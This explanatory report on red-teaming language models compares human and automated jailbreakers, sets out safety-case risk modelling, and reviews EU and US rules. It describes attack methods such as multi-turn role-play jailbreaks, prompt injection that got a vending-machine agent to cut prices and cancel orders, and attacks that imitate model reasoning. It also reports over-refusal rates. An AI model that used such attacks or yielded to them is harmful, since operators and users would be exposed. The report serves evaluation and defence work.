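OpenAI's published jailbreak tests for Astra were run on the main model without the finished product's filters. An attack that succeeds in these tests might fail in ChatGPT, so the results may make the product look weaker than it is. They also can't show whether the filters work. Microsoft advises testing with and without mitigations, which avoids both problems.

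### Break-and-fix cycles

The clinic rents its model, so the supplier may change it even if the clinic's engineers change nothing. A new model may follow the system prompt differently or correctly process a disguised request that the old one could not. The team therefore repeats the checks after every update, including updates made to fix something else.

Microsoft built such repetition into the training of its small Phi-3 models, which it describes in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). Each cycle had five stages:

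1. Staff collected or wrote examples of safe behaviour.
2. They trained the model on these, mixed with ordinary examples so that its general quality wouldn't suffer.
3. They ran benchmarks and chose the most promising versions.
4. An independent red team attacked those versions.
5. Staff used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should address.

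After several cycles, the models gave on average 75% fewer harmful answers to prompts the red team had used. This replay result probably overstates the improvement, because Microsoft had written some of its training examples in response to the red team's reports. But the red team's categories of harm didn't always match those in the training data, so the models may also have improved on problems they hadn't been trained on.

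Replaying old attacks can miss weaknesses that new ones expose. In a test of Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the series, the model resisted well-known jailbreaks, but fluent speakers of four languages used role-play over several messages to get it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

Microsoft also checked for over-refusal with XSTest, which contains harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

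| Model | Harmful prompts refused, out of 200 | Harmless prompts refused, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, the predecessor | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 163 | 6 |

Microsoft interprets these results as a tradeoff, since models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The tradeoff isn't fixed, though. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many harmless ones. So if over-refusal rises after a repair, the increase may not be necessary for safety.

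OpenAI ran a faster cycle with the UK's AI Security Institute between May and August 2025. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. Measuring with the same jailbreaks would be weak evidence on its own, but the institute's next round of attacks provided a fresh test. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. Account bans were switched off for the test; otherwise, an attacker who triggered so many alarms would probably have lost the account before finding a jailbreak.

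By 2026, retesting was a routine part of OpenAI's releases. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and tests again. For Astra, it also ran regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check whether old weaknesses have returned.

An update can also make a model worse in ways that attacks would not reveal. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. It then compared how often the two models broke its content rules. The estimated rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, while the rate of forbidden responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if the p-value was below 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories. At that threshold,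 about one in ten unchanged categories could seem to have changed, so either result might be noise. OpenAI judged the increase in sexual content too small to alter the model's overall risk.

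## What people add to automated attacks

Software can send millions of attacks, so human testers are worth their cost only if they find failures that software misses or do work that it does badly. Success rates alone don't show whether they do. Suppose software finds 90 weaknesses in a clinic's chatbot and testers find 20, of which 15 are among the 90. Without the testers, the clinic would have missed five weaknesses. Published comparisons usually report how often each side succeeded but rarely how much their findings overlapped.

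### Many messages against one

People did much better than automated attacks in an early test. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether each could get 240 harmful requests past four defences built on a small open model. The human testers worked for Scale AI, which red-teams models commercially. Up to three testers attempted each request, each starting from scratch with a 30-minute limit, and reviewers checked the successes. For the automated attacks, a request counted as broken if any of six published programs broke it.

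| Defence | Broken by people | Broken by any of six programs |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activations | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT, which trains the model against disturbed activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET, a commercial defence | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own tests) |

The testers could hold a conversation, while every program had to succeed with a single message. This difference may explain much of the gap, since 91.6% of the human successes took more than one message. Averaged over the four defences, the testers succeeded with a single message on only about 6% of the requests. This figure doesn't show how well people would do with only one message, because these testers had no reason to stop at one. A program that could hold a conversation would have made the comparison fairer.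 One such attack existed, but its developers hadn't released the code.

Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a like-for-like comparison, and add that human testing costs far more. Their more useful finding may be that the defences ranked differently under the two methods. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, but people broke it more often. A developer who relied on automated scores could therefore choose the defence that is weaker against a patient person. The extra messages may have caused this reversal too.

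Nasr and colleagues later compared people with an automated search in prompt injection attacks on AI agents. Neither could hold a conversation with the agents. The search used a language model to rewrite its attacks in response to feedback, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 20 of 29 scenarios (69%). At least one person succeeded in every scenario, including the nine that the search missed.

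But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the software had one run. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. A large group can therefore look strong even if each member is weak. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software. Nasr and colleagues expect that the software would have done considerably better with several independent runs. They also looked through its attacks and noticed no completely new strategy.

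### One expert against chance

In FAR.AI's 2026 test of leading models, Timm and colleagues compared expert judgement with random choice by running a veteran red-teamer's 500 attacks and 1,000 random combinations of the same techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
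| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks also more often worked in three or more of the five fields, while most random ones worked in only one. The expert relied on a few effective techniques and left out others that had no effect or made success less likely.

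Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on known weak points but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. Their evidence is that the expert mostly did best where random attacks also did best. Across ten combinations of model and field, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order of difficulty.

That supports the first half of the conclusion better than the second. The expert and the software could agree on which target is easiest to attack while exploiting different weaknesses. More importantly, the test gave the expert little chance to find a new kind of weakness, because the expert had to use the same techniques as the software and spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 basic strategies. A red-teamer free to invent techniques or change tactics after seeing an answer might have found something different.

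Random search is also a weak stand-in for automation, because it doesn't use earlier results to choose later attacks. The five techniques that the expert most favoured relative to random choice all raised the success rate in the random tests too. A simple program could have detected this from its first few hundred attacks and used those techniques more often. That could probably have closed some of the gap, but FAR.AI didn't test any adaptive software.

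One expert is also a very small sample. The 500 attacks give a precise estimate of how well this person's choices work, but they don't show how well another expert would do. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the three participants who tried every scenario differed so much that whether people beat the software depended on which participant was compared with it.

### Scripts and agents

The security company Dreadnode runs a practice site called Crucible, where people attack AI systems to extract hidden strings. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its puzzles. Users solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of the work, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand.

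"Automated" here usually means that a person had an idea and wrote a script to try variations of it. In more than half of the automated cases, the user also worked on the puzzle by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. This doesn't show that mixing methods lowers the success rate, because users may have switched only after their first method failed. Mulla and colleagues' recommendation to combine human ideas with automated persistence is still sensible.

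How the researchers identified automation also affects the comparison. They had no record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They labelled a session automated if it had over 1,000 requests or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious cases they used a trained classifier and language models. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Someone who lost interest after three tries therefore counts as a failure of manual work, and some of automation's lead comes from persistence. People who can write a script may also be better attackers to begin with.

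Automated attacks still have the advantage of persistence. One script failed 613 times to get private data out of a database before succeeding on the 614th attempt, and few people would have continued that long by hand. Users who succeeded manually took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for those who used automation, partly because people rarely automate a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

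AI agents can also write the scripts. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave models 70 Crucible puzzles with the same instructions that people receive, and let them write and run code. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles (61%) at least once in ten runs and succeeded in 46.9% of all its runs. The leading models averaged a 49% success rate on prompt injection, but even the best stayed below 26% on breaking into the surrounding software and on model inversion (reconstructing hidden data from a model's answers). These models are now old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current agents can't do.

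Dreadnode has since handed more of the work to an agent. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the agent organises the attack while a human operator sets the strategic direction. The paper cites the 69.5% and 47.6% from Crucible as a reason for this change, but those figures compare people who used scripts with people who didn't, so they can't show how an agent would do without a person choosing what to try.

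### Software trained to attack

Automation has worked best with models trained specifically as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned by playing against other models. It earned a reward whenever it caused a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger attacks to keep earning rewards.

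OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, using scenarios left out of the training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of people or the number of attempts on either side. Success rates depend heavily on both, as the difference between a crowd and its individual members shows. The test also covered only prompt injection, where software alone can check whether an attack has worked.

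In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red worked out how to achieve these three goals, but the goals were set in advance.

Trained automated attackers can also find strategies that people have missed. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an earlier automated attacker used strategies against the company's browser agent that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. That attacker could read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. An early version of GPT-Red later discovered a class of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning and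 worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that software can invent new attacks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many strategies its human testers found that the software missed.

An automated technique from the UK AI Security Institute also broke filters that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by large groups of people.

A company that trains its model against an automated attacker still needs a different attacker to test the result. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later had a 0.05% failure rate on direct attacks, but those attacks also came from GPT-Red, in new scenarios. People, or software developed separately, could try strategies that GPT-Red never learned. OpenAI continues to use human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red.

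### Microsoft's argument for people

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft rely heavily on automation. Their open-source tool PyRIT writes variations of a prompt, converts them into other encodings, runs published attacks and scores the answers. Repeating attacks also lets them estimate how often a failure occurs. But they argue that people should still decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

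They give three further reasons. Language models can recognise explicit sexual content, but are less reliable at judging answers about medicine or weapons. Harm also depends on culture, and most safety research comes from Western countries. Finally, someone has to judge how a reply would feel to the person receiving it, such as a user who has just lost a relative.

One reply is that some of this describes the models of early 2025. A model's ability to judge a medical answer has to be tested, and may change with each generation. A program can also pose as thousands of grieving users, far more than any team could. OpenAI says that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't supply enough varied attacks to train a model.

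This reply is more convincing about attacking than about judging. A model may become good at predicting what people find hurtful, but checking its predictions still requires collecting people's judgments. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a slur targets should have the first say. That argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so making models more accurate wouldn't refute it. In their study, too, members of a targeted group judged hate speech differently from outsiders but didn't clearly differ from them as attackers.

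People also shape automated tests through the instructions they write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real human exercises and had a language model adapt them to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacker model then used the 45 versions against five target models, including itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, but with only five original texts, something else about them may have caused the difference. The evidence on the kind of harm is better, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Changing it typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

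A higher success rate doesn't always mean better instructions. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were broadly about physical harm, but only 5.3% when they specified a particular poison. A team that pursued only the higher rate would stop testing for the more serious harm.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that automation doesn't remove humans from the process. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since a language model did the rewriting. People can leave the wording to a model, but someone is still responsible for choosing which harms to test. A test can't rule out harms it didn't cover.

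### Dividing the work

The evidence supports some parts of a division of labour much better than others.

| Task | Who does it better now | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many variations of an attack | Software | Little, since it can make far more attempts |
| Choosing promising combinations | Experts do better than chance | Tests of several experts against software that learns from its results |
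| Inventing new ways to attack | Unclear, since both have done it | A count of what each side alone found |
| Noticing a harm that nobody has listed | Probably people | Any direct comparison |
| Judging severity in context | People with the relevant knowledge or experience | Recent tests of the best models against such people |
| Repeating tests after an update | Software, if people check its grading | How often the grader needs checking |

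People are probably better at noticing new harms than automated attackers such as GPT-Red, which is rewarded for causing a failure that somebody has already defined. GPT-Red can find an unexpected route to that failure, but it gains nothing by reporting a different problem it causes along the way. A human tester can report an unexpected problem, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o began to imitate a user's voice. An agent with broader instructions might do the same, but nobody seems to have compared such an agent with human testers.

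The clinic could begin by having people, including a nurse and a pharmacist, spend a few days on open-ended testing and define the harms that matter. Software could then produce thousands of variations of each attack that worked and rerun them after every update. The nurse and the pharmacist would read a random sample of the answers, including some that the grader had marked safe. They would best spend their remaining time on long conversations and unusual situations that the software's instructions don't cover.

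A fair comparison would give several experts and several automated attackers the same target, information, number of messages and budget, then count the distinct failures that each side alone found, weighted by severity. The budget should include the cost of building the attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as some of its largest training runs of that type, and a comparison of 84% with 13% does not count it.

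## Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough

The clinic's repair reduced successful attacks from 60 to 12 out of 200 but also increased refusals. Whether patients can now use the chatbot depends partly on how much risk the clinic will accept. A 6% attack success rate might be fine for a chatbot that only books appointments and far too high for one that discusses doses. If the managers decide how much risk is acceptable only after seeing the results, they will be tempted to conclude that 12 successful attacks is acceptable.

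### Five steps from results to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to companies that develop leading models. The clinic could follow them too.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The requirement should also name the attackers the company has in mind. The clinic might require that nobody without medical training can get a dangerous dose within an hour of trying.
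2. List the safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as the quick repair of known jailbreaks, keep the others effective.
3. Document the evidence, which can come from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it or review what the company has gathered.
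4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The first step largely determines how demanding the others are. Almost any safeguard would meet a requirement to "make misuse harder", whereas testers could show that a safeguard fails the clinic's one-hour requirement. Companies often derive such requirements from their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had committed to.

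The five steps don't specify where a company should set the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the paper by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, as one way to set it.

### Measuring delay

Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer starts with the broad claim that the guarded model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm per year, then breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The argument covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, whose projects would take them more than two weeks.

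Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of a harmful project. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, in any wording and any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

Each tester's results form an evasion cost curve, which shows how many requests the tester has had answered after a given time spent on evasion. The curve rises steadily if the tester gets a few answers every week, but it stays flat and then climbs steeply if the tester gets nothing for three weeks and then finds a universal jailbreak.

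Account bans would disrupt this test, since testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. Instead, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them whenever they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that testers can't try, such as using a stolen identity. If a tester spends 36 days getting 60 requests answered and would have been banned 12 times, and a new account takes two days, the total time is 36 + (12 × 2) = 60 days.

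The hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list before the next update, but the experts judged that a real novice could use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the filters after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to show how well this works, the developer can give several testers variations of one jailbreak and see how long each variation keeps working.

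### Converting delay into risk

If evasion takes far longer than the model's help would save, experts can conclude without any mathematics that the safeguards deter novices. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI adds. Its central relation is

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

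The symbols mean the following:

- $r$ is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered.
- $Q$ is the number of such requests per day that an attacker would make to the unguarded model, so $r/Q$ is the number of days the work takes without safeguards.
- $E(r)$ is the total extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those $r$ requests, including the time added for bans.
- $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance that a project succeeds if the attacker spends $t$ days on it with the unguarded model.
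- $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the same chance with the guarded model.

Under this relation, safeguards delay an attacker without changing what the attacker can eventually achieve. Suppose a project requires 60 answers and an attacker would make two requests a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 90 days as after 30 days without them.

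Delay reduces risk because many people give up. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the average damage per success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ days in the situation being considered, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The developer calculates $R$ for the guarded model and for a world without the model. The difference is the uplift.

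Equation 2, the paper's formula for a world without the model, almost certainly contains a misprint. It uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, the chance of success with the unguarded model, where $p_{\text{none}}$, the chance of success without any model, clearly belongs. Clymer and colleagues define $p_{\text{none}}$ but never use it in an equation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 people a year attempt some harmful project. Those who give up early always fail, and those who finish have a 20% chance of success. The integral then reduces to 20% of the share who last long enough to finish.

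| Situation | Days to finish | Attackers who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 5% | 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 40% | 50 × 0.40 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Guarded model | 90 | 8% | 50 × 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.8 |

The unguarded model adds 3.5 expected successful attacks a year and the guarded one adds 0.3, so the safeguards remove about 91% of the added risk. Equation 2 as printed subtracts the unguarded model's total from the guarded model's, giving 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, which wrongly implies that releasing the model prevents attacks.

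An uplift of 0.3 means roughly one additional success every three years. That might be tolerable if a success meant a costly computer failure, but not if it meant an epidemic. The model helps a company compare its safeguards with a threshold, but someone still has to choose it.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs cautiously enough to avoid underestimating the risk.

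The least certain input in the example is the share of attackers who would last 90 days, set at 8%. Few people have attempted large-scale harm of this kind, so the figure would come from surveying experts. If the true share were 15%, there would be 1.5 expected successes and the uplift would be 1.0, more than three times the uplift in the example. More red teaming would not make this estimate more reliable. The paper's outline of the safety case also lists expert assessment as the only evidence for several other claims, including that the requests are representative.

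The expected number of successes also depends on how much attackers differ. Suppose half of them can evade the safeguards in 10 days and the other half need 110. The average is still 60, but the first group finishes after 40 days and the second after 140. If 30% of attackers would last 40 days and 4% would last 140, the expected number of successes is 1.7, about twice the 0.8 calculated from the average. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating $E(r)$ as a random variable. But a developer with only a few testers will know little about the fastest attackers, who contribute most of the risk.

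The uplift model also assumes that the AI's availability doesn't change the number of attempts, but an AI known to be helpful might tempt more people to try. If the guarded model raised the number of attempts from 50 to 75, the expected successes would rise to 1.2. Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. But they could use the guarded model only for what its filters don't block and find the rest elsewhere, which might save them much of the 60 days.

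The safety case requires testers who are more capable than novices, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. But the UK institute's experts needed only about seven hours to break a well-defended system. With a delay that short, the project in the example would take little more than 30 days, and the expected number of successes would be close to 4, the number expected without safeguards. The developer would then have to show that novices are much slower, or that bans and repairs add the weeks of delay that the safety case needs.

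The argument is weakest for harms that require only a few answers. Suppose a project needs three answers and an attacker can get them in an afternoon. That delay would deter almost no one. A ban after the third answer would come too late, and so would a filter update the next day. Cybersecurity may include such cases, because a single answer can contain working attack code. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. For these, a company needs evidence that its safeguards block the first harmful answer, and the attack success rate is more informative than the time an attack takes.

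Harms that people can cause in many ways are also difficult to test for, since no set of requests can cover every route. The paper suggests testing the route that looks easiest or most like legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that route, they probably can't get help with the others, but the developer has to justify the choice of route.

### Bounties, disclosure and repair after release

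Once a model is public, far more people look for jailbreaks, and one of them may publish a method that anyone can copy. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to reduce the risk within a month if it is heading above the threshold. If better safeguards aren't ready in time, the developer restricts access to the model.

To check whether a month is short enough, the paper simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. With the paper's illustrative settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. There would be no such margin if a project took only a few days.

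A deadline also does little good if jailbreaks appear often. If each jailbreak in the invented example raises the risk to the unguarded rate for one month, it adds (4 − 0.8)/12, or about 0.27 expected successes, nearly as much as the guarded model otherwise adds in a year. With four such months a year, the uplift would be about 1.4. It could be higher, because everyone already partway through a project would speed up at the same time. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, so frequent failures are a realistic concern.

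The month begins only when the developer notices the problem. Offering a bounty for reported jailbreaks can help the developer notice sooner, but it reveals only what people choose to report, and some finders will prefer to sell a jailbreak elsewhere or use it themselves. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. These prices are useful evidence. If every working jailbreak costs more than $30,000, the novices in the safety case can't afford one, though wealthier attackers can.

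Researchers who report a jailbreak usually also want to publish it. Publishing early helps attackers, but if researchers have to wait indefinitely, the company has less reason to fix the problem quickly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which researchers told OpenAI how to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. They published their paper 90 days after reporting the problem, and OpenAI changed the product only after the paper came out.

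The European Union's code of practice for the largest models sets a shorter limit. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code may delay publication of independent evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The code doesn't oblige them to finish repairs by then. Companies must also give the evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

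The code also forbids companies from training their models on these evaluators' tests without permission. This helps keep the attacks useful as held-out tests, but a company may have to ask before using them to improve its safeguards.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of what it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. This duty has applied since August 2025. It doesn't apply to a business that only rents a model, like the clinic.

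The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office says it will normally begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough.

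An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the enforcement date for the largest models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponed duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some hiring software.

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

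The safety chapter resembles the UK institute's five steps. Before release, a signatory must:

- define measurable levels of risk and explain which ones it considers acceptable
- test its mitigations against attacks such as jailbreaking, as thoroughly as its reliance on them warrants
- leave a safety margin in case attackers get around the mitigations
- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed
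- go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable

The signatory also sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would invalidate that justification. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to present only flattering ones. For its most capable models, the signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the signatory has 2 to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm.

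The code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand. The company proposes its own standard, and the AI Office has to judge whether it is adequate. This flexibility is sensible while the measurements are so uncertain, but it requires a regulator with enough experts to challenge a weak argument. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

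President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new AI models on June 2, 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to selected partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence, according to a passage quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

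The classified test measures what a model can do but doesn't test whether safeguards prevent people from using those abilities, and outsiders can't check the results. The government also has compulsory powers outside the scheme, such as the export controls it put on Fable 5 ten days after the order.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more safeguards than most official bodies, but it has no regulations to enforce. Its five steps are advice.

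### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for Bing Chat and GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They objected mainly to vague promises to regulators and the public, and considered the testing itself necessary.

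A paper on six red-teaming exercises found that organisers often had no clear definition of what they were testing for. Only three of the exercises led to the publication of specific harmful examples, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found harmful behaviour, but it was often unclear whether anyone had fixed the problems, and none led a company to cancel a release. The paper warned that without better reporting, red teaming could become a stamp of approval.

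Later work has answered some of these complaints.

| Complaint in 2024 | What has changed | Has this met the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague aims and criteria for success | Anthropic and FAR.AI have published their grading rules and cut-offs for a universal jailbreak | Yes, in the most detailed reports |
| Little information about effort and cost | Anthropic has published testers' hours and bounty payments, and FAR.AI the cost per jailbreak | Partly, because bounty payments leave out staff time |
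| No standard for reports | The EU code lists what companies must report | Partly, because the full reports go to the regulator and the international standard is unfinished |
| Unclear follow-up | OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds mitigations and tests again | Partly, because companies often omit the success rate before or after the repair |
| No release cancelled | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026 | Only in part |

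The last complaint is the most serious. The Mythos case shows that concern about a model's abilities can stop a release, but not that a company would stop one because red teamers had broken its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks. It may have had good reasons, since it could rely on its repairs and on other layers, such as account bans. But an outsider can't tell which result, if any, would have delayed the launch.

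Defenders of red teaming can reply that cancelling releases isn't its main purpose. If testers find a fault and engineers repair it, the release can go ahead more safely. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their sample was small and came from public reports, so they couldn't see what companies did privately.

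This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to find faults. It is less convincing when a company cites red teaming as proof that a model is safe enough, because a company whose releases always go ahead may be repairing faults effectively or approving every release automatically. To tell which, outsiders need to know what standard the company set before testing and whether the final version met it. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red teams includes what level of risk is acceptable, who is responsible for the repairs, and how anyone will check that they worked. The clinic could answer all three on one page before its testers begin, and name the person who will keep the chatbot offline if it fails.
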